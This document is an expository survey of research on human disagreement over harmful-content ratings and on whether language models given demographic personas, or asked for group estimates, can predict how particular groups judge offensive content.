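People's beliefs can predict their ratings much better than their demographics do when those beliefs concern the same subject as the content. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, including five that expressed prejudice against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to consider those five posts less racist (r = −0.57). These scores accounted for about 33% of the variance in the ratings, and gender for about 3%.

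The 33% isn't comparable with the 2% in PluriHarms, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the five posts, which removes much of the noise. The scale also overlapped with the posts. It measured, among other things, denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". Somebody who agreed with that claim would score high on the scale and rate the post as less racist. Still, a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction.

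Personal experience also matters. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. After adjusting for demographics and attitudes, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic. If a person without that experience would call 20% of comments toxic, a similar person with it would call about 27% toxic. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people, but 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted, perhaps because witnesses become desensitised. The link with being a target may arise partly because people who consider more comments toxic also remember more toxic comments aimed at them. Participants reported these experiences after rating the comments, and the rating task could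 have influenced their answers.

The same trait can predict higher ratings for some content and lower ratings for other content. Liberals gave lower ratings than conservatives to the chatbot requests in PluriHarms, but higher ratings to the prejudiced posts used by Sap and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives in ratings of general comments. People with advanced degrees were more likely than people with only a high school education to call those comments toxic, but in PluriHarms more education predicted lower ratings. A rule such as "educated people are more lenient" would therefore fit PluriHarms but not the comments Kumar and colleagues used.

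The largest of these studies to compare countries is D3, described in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023). In D3, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in the region covering China and culturally related countries (both 0.80), and highest in Arab countries (1.19). Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them.

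Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Some of the 39.5% may come from how people use a rating scale, because some avoid the extremes whatever they think. Values explained some of the differences between individuals. People who cared more about protecting others from harm than other people in their country did gave higher ratings, by about 0.14 points for each point on a five-point measure of care.

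Some of the regional differences may come from language. Everybody in the study read the comments in English and could say when they didn't understand one. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that people in the first three regions found English harder. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some ratings from other regions are guesses about comments that the raters didn't understand.

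Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report in *D3CODE* that comments mentioning religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the eight regions most. In four regions, including North America and the Arab countries, the majority found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while in the other four, including Western Europe, the majority did not. But each region's majority could rest on as few as three people, so these splits are better treated as illustrations than as evidence of what a region thinks.

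### Should a dataset average disagreement away?

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label, usually by majority vote. If each item has a right answer and each rater independently makes mistakes on 10% of items, a majority of three will be wrong on only 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). This is a good reason to use majority votes when raters apply a rulebook.

Majority voting suppresses minority opinions by the same arithmetic. Suppose 10% of people sincerely find a post harmful and nobody else does. They will be the majority in only 2.8% of random panels of three. If they are the people the post attacks, the dataset will almost always record it as harmless. A vote count doesn't show whether a dissenting rater made a mistake or knows what a slur means to the people it targets.

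Averaging also removes information about uncertainty from the labels used to train models. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, on majority votes from HateXplain. Its accuracy was 80% on posts where the raters had agreed and 58% on the rest. When it made mistakes on posts that divided raters between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. Some of the drop in accuracy was inevitable, because a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way with three different raters. The overconfidence is more worrying, because a company might use the model's confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

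Training on the full set of ratings did not raise accuracy on the disputed posts. A third version, which learned each rater's labels separately and averaged the predictions, was less overconfident but also less accurate. Keeping disagreement in the data could still be useful, since a model that represented minority views well would sometimes contradict the majority label and so appear less accurate. The researchers conclude that the changes should come earlier, when the data is collected, for example by using graded scales and recruiting raters from the communities that posts attack. However, PluriHarms shows that people still disagree when they use graded scales, and recruiting from those communities exposes raters to more abuse directed at their own group.

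The main objection to keeping disagreement is that a moderation rule has to produce one decision for each post, even when people disagree. Judging a post harmful also doesn't determine what to do about it. Kumar and colleagues found that 30% of their participants would never remove a comment from the internet, including some who had rated at least one comment as extremely toxic. Personal filters can give different users different results, but they don't solve the problem of threats, because a threat can endanger its target even if the target never sees it.

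A company has to decide which posts to remove, but it doesn't have to discard people's ratings first. If it keeps them, it can remove posts that at least 30% of people find harmful, for example, or give more weight to ratings from the people a post attacks. It can also change its rule later without collecting new labels. The ratings are useful for choosing a rule, but they don't determine which one is right. Davani and colleagues warn that if a group tends to find more or less content offensive, that doesn't necessarily mean it should have a different moderation policy.

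Keeping individual ratings helps little if each item has only three, because much of the disagreement could be chance. Recruiting enough raters from every group is expensive, so some researchers have asked a language model to answer as members of those groups would.

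## Does giving a model a demographic persona make it judge like that group?

A demographic persona is a prompt that tells a model to answer as someone of a given gender, age, race or education level. If personas worked, researchers could get the views of 50 Black women or 50 retired men for a few cents without recruiting them. Most tests have found small benefits or none. A September 2026 test of 23 models found that personas made many of the models worse at matching the judgments of some of the groups named in the prompts, especially on offensive content.

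### A persona prompt and a fair test

Occhipinti and colleagues begin each persona prompt with a profile, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". They then show the model a Reddit comment and ask how offensive it finds the comment, listing five answers from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". They record the probability the model gives each answer and treat these probabilities as a prediction of how the group's ratings are spread.

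A fair test also runs the same model on the same comment without the profile, as an unconditioned judge, and compares both predictions with ratings from real members of the named group. A high score with the persona proves little by itself, because the model might have scored as well without it. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore report the change in their similarity score, which is based on the earth mover's distance and runs from 0 to 1:

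change = similarity with the persona − similarity without it

Their example is the profane comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies. Four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's predictions and how similar each is to the two sets of ratings.

| Prompt | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Similarity to the men | Similarity to the women |
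|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| **Man** | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| **Woman** | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The woman persona raised similarity to the women's ratings from 0.64 to 0.67, so it narrowly passes the test. But the man persona matched the women's ratings much better, at 0.80. A persona can therefore beat the unconditioned judge without capturing anything specific to the group it names, and a careful test would also include personas of other groups. Researchers average over thousands of texts because eight ratings of one comment are too few to support conclusions about personas in general.

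### Earlier tests

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first estimated how much a persona could help by analysing ten datasets of subjective ratings, including several on toxic or offensive content. The raters' recorded characteristics, mostly demographics, explained at most about 10% of the variance in ratings, and only 2.9% for the offensiveness of Reddit comments.

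They then gave these characteristics to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and had them predict individual ratings. On the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, personas reduced the average error by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, but the predictions explained no more of the variance in ratings than they did without personas. The personas probably moved the models' ratings as a whole closer to the human average, because helping the models tell strict raters from lenient ones should have increased the variance explained. Most of the improvement came from models that had started with large errors, while GPT-4's error rose slightly.

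Personas worked much better on a survey about the 2012 US election. People's characteristics, which here included their political attitudes, explained 72% of the variance in how they voted. Across 42 survey questions, one of the best models captured about 81% of what the characteristics could explain. Its predictions were poor only on questions where the characteristics explained less than about 10%, and most datasets of harm ratings fall in that range. Models can evidently use a persona when it contains the relevant information, but a rater's age and race are weak predictors of how they will rate a particular comment.

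*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The main prompt asked how, for example, "a White person" would rate the text, which is closer to predicting a group's reaction than to playing a member of it. The results were inconsistent. On offensiveness, naming a Black person reduced GPT-3.5's error in predicting Black raters' scores by about 0.18 points, made no clear difference to GPT-4's, and increased Mistral 7B's by 0.31 points.

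Even the improvement in GPT-3.5 is doubtful. When the prompt named a Black person, the model failed to give a valid rating for 71% of comments, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. The improvement was therefore measured only on the comments the model validly rated, which may well have been the milder ones.

### Whose ratings does an unconditioned judge match?

A model without a persona may already favour one group's view, which is one reason to use personas. Sun and colleagues found that most of the nine models they tested were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. GPT-4's average error on offensiveness was about 0.22 points larger for Black raters and for Asian raters than for White raters. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found differences by raters' race and age in GPT-4o and Claude. On offensiveness,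 the models' error grew by 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, or about 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

Some of the racial gap could arise without any bias in the models. POPQUORN, the dataset that Sun and colleagues used, has about nine raters per comment, and often only one or two of them are Black. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from their group's true average by 1 point. A judge that predicted every group's average perfectly would still be off by about 1 point when compared with a single Black rater, but by only about 0.4 points (1/√6) when compared with the average of six White raters.

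Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this problem by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. Before this correction, judges given no persona were closest to White and college-educated raters across the three tasks. Their similarity to White raters exceeded their similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and by 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The correction removed much of this gap for base models and reversed it in a few. It also shrank the gap for instruction-tuned models, but all of them remained closer to White raters.

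This default is weaker for offensiveness than for the other two tasks, rating the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. On offensiveness, the gap between White and Black raters averaged only 0.023 for instruction-tuned models even before the correction, and three of the 12 showed no gap or the opposite one. The pattern for education reversed, with nine of the 12 closest to raters with a high school education or less. A company can't assume that its judge has the same default for every kind of content.

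American racial categories also miss differences between countries. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models used for content moderation with groups of raters defined by age, gender and region. On three datasets, the models behaved most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth, the closest groups varied by model.

### What personas did to 23 models

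Occhipinti and colleagues then tested whether personas could correct these defaults. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts, and 23 openly available models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, so the researchers could compare the two.

Personas improved 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

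The results for separate groups are more worrying. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black person reduced the similarity between its ratings and those of Black raters by 0.074 on average. The drop was 0.087 for Black women (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.132) and 0.035 for women as a whole. The similarity score divides the distance between predicted and real ratings by 4, so a drop of 0.074 means the distance grew by about 0.3, as if 30% of the predicted ratings had each moved one step further from the real ones.

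Averaging across groups and tasks hid these losses. Personas improved some groups' scores and worsened others'. Across the three tasks, for example, similarity rose by 0.009 for White men and fell by 0.036 for Black women. Personas also had little average effect on politeness and intimacy, so including those tasks made the losses on offensiveness look smaller. For Black raters, the loss was 0.074 on offensiveness but 0.033 across all three tasks.

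The researchers repeated the experiment with a different prompt, in which the model states its own race or age in a short interview. Personas now reduced instruction-tuned models' similarity to all 16 groups tested, and the losses in similarity were larger than before. This effect therefore appears with more than one wording, but its size depends on how the prompt introduces the persona.

### Exaggerated differences

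To see why personas failed, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's offensiveness ratings differ from the overall human average and compared that with how far the persona moved the judges' ratings. The figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

| Persona | Real difference from the average | Shift in instruction-tuned judges | Shift in base models |
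|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| **Black** | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| **Asian** | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| **Man** | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| **Woman** | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| **Black woman** | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but model judges given a Black persona exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the woman persona made the judges noticeably stricter. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas activate a stereotype of these groups as easily offended.

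Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, though. The Black persona overshot the real difference by only 0.028, while similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074. That loss is nearly as large as the persona's 0.080 shift in ratings, which suggests that many judges already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. For those judges, even a shift equal to the real difference would have reduced similarity. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised offensiveness ratings, the more similarity fell (a correlation of −0.93).

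The politeness results support this explanation. Without personas, the judges rated the emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Personas tended to raise the judges' ratings and so improve similarity. But only 5 of the 11 personas moved ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. For instance, Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but the Asian persona made judges rate them as more polite. A developer who tested only politeness might have concluded that personas worked, when they had mostly corrected an error that affected every group.

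Personality descriptions can also exaggerate differences between people or attach them to the wrong traits. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) compared human raters with four openly available models that played Myers-Briggs personality types. Some traits affected the models more than they affected people. Among people, "feeling" types labelled more content as hateful, whereas "thinking" and "judging" traits increased the models' confidence that a post was hateful.

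### Base models and larger models

Averaged over the three tasks, personas moved base models closer to every group. Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible source of the losses, since the two versions of each model otherwise share the same origins. The gain remained when the researchers counted only each model's most likely rating, so the base models' flat predictions don't fully explain it.

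Base models are still a poor solution. Personas increased their similarity scores by 0.014 on average, but without personas they scored 0.077 lower than the instruction-tuned versions. There is also little evidence that they captured each group's view of offensiveness. The Black persona raised their ratings by only 0.005, a tenth of the real difference. Without personas, base models rated the comments as more offensive than people did, and most personas lowered their ratings towards the human average.

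Larger models didn't use personas better. Among instruction-tuned models, size correlated strongly with similarity to human ratings (0.85), but across all 23 models it had almost no correlation with the change a persona produced (0.016). A small model might misinterpret a sarcastic comment and get its predictions wrong for every group. A larger model is more likely to interpret the sarcasm correctly, which improves its predictions for every group without necessarily helping it predict how Black and White raters' reactions differ.

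The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and all 23 models had to choose a rating without first writing out any reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but none of the studies in this section tested them.

### More varied labels

Researchers have had more success using personas to widen the range of labels. For *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) took 1,000 short descriptions of people from a public collection, such as a retiree in Auckland who enjoys Sunday barbecues. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, label 571 posts as toxic or not under each persona. The labels varied much more than when the same models ran 1,000 times without a persona. The differences were also repeatable, as the personas' ranking by accuracy stayed almost the same when 90 of them for each model labelled the posts another 30 times.

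Variety in a model's judgments is useful only if it resembles the variety among people, and the study gives limited evidence that it does. Mistral generally agreed more with the human majority without a persona. Adding the word "black" or "conservative" to neutral descriptions changed the average toxicity ratings very little, though the differences were larger on some individual posts. In Qwen2, Black personas rated a greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur 2.3 points less toxic, on a five-point scale, than conservative personas did. Sap and colleagues had found a similar pattern in people. That greeting had the largest difference of its kind in the set, so it shows the effect of a persona at its strongest.

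Personas can also produce too little variety. Sarumi and colleagues had Llama 2 13B play raters described in two existing datasets. On tweets about Brexit and immigration, the six personas agreed with each other more than the six human raters did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 to 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, compared with 0.35 for the humans. In a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, one of the eight personas, a white British woman called Olivia, was the closest match for seven of the eight human raters.

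The Brexit result may partly come from a badly worded prompt. The human raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech, but the paper's example prompt asks whether a tweet expresses "hate towards Brexit". A tweet that insults immigrants while praising Brexit would get different answers to those two questions.

### More accurate hate speech labels

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, report a clearer benefit. They gave three models 500 posts from HateXplain, which human raters had labelled as normal, offensive or hateful, and tried 21 personas with one characteristic each. They counted confusing neighbouring categories as an error of 1. For Mistral Medium, 11 of the 21 personas significantly improved its labels, and the best reduced its average error from 0.72 to 0.55. But 16 of the 21 made Qwen3 32B's labels significantly worse,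 and GPT-OSS 120B changed less than either.

These labels are majority votes, and HateXplain doesn't record the raters' demographics, so the result can't show that a model judged like the group named in its persona. Mistral's best personas were an atheist, a White person and someone who is "not lonely", and loneliness has no obvious connection with recognising hate speech. All three models tended to judge posts too harshly, and the most accurate personas did so less, so the personas probably worked by making Mistral more lenient.

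The models also had to pick out the words that justified each label, and the researchers compared these with the words that people had highlighted. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of words, and several made it worse. If a persona had helped a model understand a post as a particular group does, it should have improved the choice of words at least sometimes. A general change in leniency would more easily explain an improvement in the labels alone.

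Yang and colleagues also tested personas on film reviews and common-sense questions, where they did know the raters' age and ethnicity. Personas did not significantly improve agreement with the corresponding group, and sometimes reduced it.

*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that, for each of six minority groups, a persona belonging to the group identified hate speech against it more accurately than an outsider persona did. Giving the personas more background improved most results and narrowed the gap in false alarms and missed cases. But a persona that detects hate speech accurately won't necessarily match the ratings of the group's members, who may disagree with one another or with the dataset's labels. Comparing two personas also doesn't show whether either is more accurate than a model with no persona.

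### How much detail to include

Adding more characteristics to a persona does not reliably improve agreement with human raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the characteristics recorded in five datasets, using five models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three characteristics. Mistral 7B, for example, reached a kappa of 0.32 when told the rater's LGBTQ status and politics, compared with 0.28 without a persona. The full profile of eight characteristics was never the best and usually made agreement significantly worse.

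The benefit of short personas is probably smaller than reported. Eight characteristics give 92 possible personas with one, two or three of them, but only one with all eight. The best of 92 prompts will often look good partly by chance, so the researchers would need to test it on new ratings. The evidence that the full profile does harm is more convincing because it doesn't depend on picking the best of many prompts.

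Personas mostly failed to improve models' judgments of politeness and offensiveness. Four of the five models did best on politeness with no persona. On offensiveness, naming the rater's race raised Qwen2.5 7B's kappa from 0.21 to 0.26, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues found losses on the same comments. The two results may be compatible, because Qwen's kappa combines all raters, most of whom are White, so a gain for White raters could outweigh a loss for Black raters.

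Implying a persona is even less reliable than describing it explicitly. In *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models rate toxicity as people with stated demographics, beliefs and experiences. The models had mixed success in reproducing known differences between raters. When given only a name common in a particular population, they generally failed to reproduce those differences.

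### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict mostly because they measured different things. Fröhling and colleagues found that personas led to more varied judgments, and Yang and colleagues found that they improved agreement with majority labels. Neither result shows that a judge moved closer to the group named in its prompt. When researchers compared judges with that group's own ratings of offensiveness, personas had inconsistent effects or made agreement worse.

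The kind of judgement matters too, because a persona can predict a vote much better than it can predict a toxicity rating. Models also differ in ways that nobody has fully explained. For example, Mistral Medium and Qwen3 gave opposite results. The negative results are less independent than they appear, because Sun, Kamruzzaman, Occhipinti and their colleagues all used the same Reddit comments and emails from POPQUORN. Anything unusual about those texts or their raters would affect all three studies.

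Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer another explanation, based on three datasets and nine prompted models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They split each person's judgement into three parts:

judgement = typical view of the text + effect of the person's demographics + everything else about the person

Individual differences are by far the largest source of disagreement. In these datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. When researchers score predictions for one person at a time, individual differences hide any small benefit from a persona. Averaging over *n* people shrinks the variance from these differences to 1/*n* of its original size but preserves the demographic effect.

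The results fit this account. Accuracy for individuals, averaged over the offensive and inoffensive labels, was 58.7% without personas and 58.9% with them. For groups, the typical error in the predicted share of people who would find a text offensive fell from about 51 to 48 percentage points. For all raters together, it fell from 44 to 36 points, at least when the model first wrote out how the person's background might affect their reaction.

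The largest improvement came from averaging over everybody, which is odd because that requires no knowledge of how groups differ. Part of the improvement probably comes simply from personas making the model's answers vary. A judge without a persona sees only the text, so it gives essentially the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, and its predicted share is close to 0% or 100%. If 40% of people find a post offensive, that prediction is off by about 40 or 60 points. Personas change some of the answers, which brings the average closer to 40% even if the model assigns the "yes" answers to the wrong people.

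Wang and colleagues also tested models directly for knowledge of particular groups. They took texts where a group's reaction differed from its usual reaction, and checked whether the model predicted the direction of the difference. Prompted models that first reasoned about the person's background beat chance, but by less than 4 percentage points. Models that received the profile without this reasoning step mostly predicted no difference. Reasoning therefore seems to recover a little real information about groups.

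The same models did better when they directly estimated the share of people who would find a text offensive. Without any persona, their typical error was about 25 points, compared with 36 for the best average of persona answers.

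## Can a model predict what a group will find harmful?

A researcher who wants to know how women would judge a comment can prompt a model to answer as a woman, or ask it what share of women would find the comment toxic. With a persona, each answer represents one imagined woman's verdict, so the researcher has to collect many answers to estimate a share. Group prediction produces an estimate directly, such as 40%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, direct estimates were closer to the real shares than averaged persona answers.

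Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for political opinions and interest in books. They had models estimate how groups such as Democrats or Black Americans had answered survey questions. When Anthropic's Opus wrote out a percentage for each answer, it put about 23% of people under the wrong answer on average. When it produced 30 individual answers instead, it misplaced 33%. Some of that difference is sampling noise, because even 30 random draws from the real answers would misplace about 12%. GPT-4 misplaced 55% when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to each answer, whereas assuming that every answer was equally common would have misplaced 36%.

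Models can evidently describe a group's opinions better than they can simulate them. But people guessing how groups had answered did almost as well as the models, and Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a social science survey on guesses about other people's opinions.

### When a guess beats a real label

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that guessing a group's view is sometimes better than collecting labels from a few of its members. For example, nobody can observe the share of all women who would find a comment toxic. A few women's labels, a person's guess and a model's guess are all estimates of that share, so researchers can compare their errors.

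An estimate can be wrong in two ways. Its bias, *b*, is how far it is from the true share on average, and its variance, *V*, is how much it scatters around its own average. The scatter is as likely to add to the bias as to offset it, so when the error is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears:

expected squared error of one estimate = *b*² + *V*

A label from a randomly chosen member of the group has no bias, but it can only be 1 (toxic) or 0 (not toxic). If the true share is *p*, the label is 1 with probability *p* and misses by 1 − *p*. Otherwise it is 0 and misses by *p*. This gives

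expected squared error of one label = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's estimate is therefore better than one member's label when

*b*² + *V* < *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. If we estimate that share from one member's label, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging *n* labels divides this error by *n*, so five labels have an error of 0.048. A model that overestimates the share by 0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.01, has an error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05, so it is about as accurate as five labels. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a general method for expressing a model's accuracy as a number of human respondents in this way.

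The model in this example isn't especially accurate, since a squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of 22 percentage points. It beats one label because the group is divided, which makes a single label a poor guide to the group's views. If only 5% of the group found the comment toxic, one label would have a squared error of 0.0475, slightly lower than the model's. If everybody agreed, one label would be exactly right.

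Averaging several guesses helps less than averaging labels, because people or models often make the same mistakes. If *c* is the correlation between the errors of any two guesses, after subtracting their shared bias, the average of *k* guesses has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V*/*k*

Only the last term shrinks as more guesses come in. If people underestimate the share by 0.1 on average, with a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25 between guesses (all invented figures), one guess has an error of 0.05 and the average of ten has an error of 0.023. The error stays above 0.02 however many guesses are added. When *p* is 0.4, twelve labels from group members bring the error to 0.02, and further labels keep reducing it.

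Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* that different models make similar mistakes. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate certain behaviour is in certain places, such as laughing at a job interview, and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. But those people were giving their own views, not predicting the average, so the result mainly confirms that one person's rating is a poor estimate of an average. The errors of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.60. All four overestimated how appropriate Americans find kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9, so averaging their predictions wouldn't have corrected the error.

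### A test on 120 comments

To compare models with people, Amin and colleagues built on a dataset that Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. The dataset has 120 social media comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with a balanced range of toxicity. On average, about 54 women and 54 men rated how toxic they personally found each comment, and the share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" counted as the true figure for their group. Another 258 people, who had not seen these ratings, estimated the share of women or men who would choose those labels.

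Duan and colleagues found that when every answer cost the same, people's guesses about a group gave worse estimates than an equal number of labels from the group itself. The guesses varied less than the labels but were much more biased, because people tended to underestimate the share for toxic comments and overestimate it for harmless ones. Guesses were worth buying only when labels from the group cost more and the budget was small. In that case, the best approach was to collect many cheap guesses and correct them using one to three labels from group members.

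Amin and colleagues added ratings and guesses from non-binary people and put the same question to language models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The main comparison used three GPT models. For women, men and non-binary people, one model estimate had a smaller squared error than either one person's guess or one label from a member of the group. For women, the group with the most detailed results for this comparison, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

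This is a saving for projects that would otherwise collect only three to five labels per item, but so few labels are a low standard for a model to meet. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, an estimate from four women's labels will typically be off by 24 percentage points. A project that can afford 50 raters per group would lose a lot of accuracy by switching to a model. The choice of model family could also change whether the model did better than the human raters, and some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families.

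Running the same model repeatedly barely helped, because its answers hardly varied and its bias remained. Mixing models from different families reduced the error a little, but often not below the best single model's. Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Defining the levels of toxicity generally helped the two GPT-OSS models, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse.

### Why people might guess worse than a model

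Amin and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is a mistaken picture of who belongs to the group. For example, an older person estimating how Gen Z would react to the slang word "slay" may think mainly of the few young people they know. The second arises when the person turns that picture into a judgement. They might take "slay" as violent, for instance, because they would use it that way themselves.

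These biases cause more error when they go in the same direction. If each lowers an estimate by 0.1, the total bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 you get by squaring each bias separately and adding the results. If one instead raises the estimate by 0.1, they cancel out. The researchers argue that a person's background shapes both biases, so they tend to reinforce each other. A model gets its picture of a group mostly from pre-training, while later training and the prompt influence how it turns that picture into a number, so there is less reason to expect its two biases to go in the same direction.

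The evidence for this account is indirect. People predicted the other gender's judgements less accurately than their own gender's, while the model was about equally accurate for both. But the effect was strong only when women predicted men's judgements, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it, and the researchers couldn't measure the two biases separately. When they compared models before and after instruction tuning, they found that tuning cut the variance in Gemma 3 12B from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. Instruction tuning thus makes a model's answers steadier but can also push them in one direction, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious about toxic content.

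### Narrow groups and differences between groups

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse on groups that appear less often in their training data. They tested this on the safety ratings in DICES. For all 16 models, the error grew as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the population.

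Some of this increase may come from small samples. A subgroup in DICES can have ten members or fewer, so its measured average may be far from the true one, and even a perfect prediction would appear wrong. That can't fully explain the increase, though, because several models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. The researchers suggest that these men may be well represented in the training data. DICES contains no human guesses about other groups, so the test doesn't show whether people would have found the narrower groups just as hard to predict.

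A model can also score well without distinguishing between groups. Suppose 70% of men and 85% of non-binary people find a comment toxic. A model that predicts 78% for both groups is off by only 7 or 8 points, but it predicts no difference between them. Amin and colleagues therefore measured how well the predicted difference between two groups' judgements of each comment correlated with the actual difference.

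In predicting differences between men and non-binary people, people who judged on behalf of their own group achieved a correlation of 0.31. They did better than most of the 19 models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B (0.05) and a reasoning version of Qwen3 32B (0.07). Only GPT-5.1, with low or medium reasoning effort, did about as well as people. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people. Neither people nor models could predict differences between women and non-binary people, because the two groups mostly agreed with each other.

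The human advantage is modest, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the differences. It may also be an underestimate, because only about 15 non-binary people rated each comment, so the figure treated as true could easily be off by 12 points. But with 19 models and three pairs of groups, a few of the significant results may be due to chance.

### Explicit reasoning can make predictions worse

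In the same study, letting a model reason before it answered often made its predictions less accurate, especially predictions about non-binary people. For example, one comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that the insult wasn't aimed at non-binary people because they are not men. It predicted that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but 89% did.

Amin and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for cases where a model is asked how many people would object but instead assesses whether they have grounds to object under the definitions in the prompt. In the models whose reasoning they examined, this tended to lower the estimates. It made Qwen3 32B less accurate, since its estimates were already slightly low. It made the smaller Qwen3 8B more accurate, since its average estimate without reasoning was 79%, compared with a true average of 63%.

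*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in older models. It compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason on problems that have one checkable answer, such as mathematics. The models predicted what share of raters would apply a label, such as "hate speech". On items that had divided the raters, the reasoning models did better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The researchers also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 34 of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model took account of people's different backgrounds.

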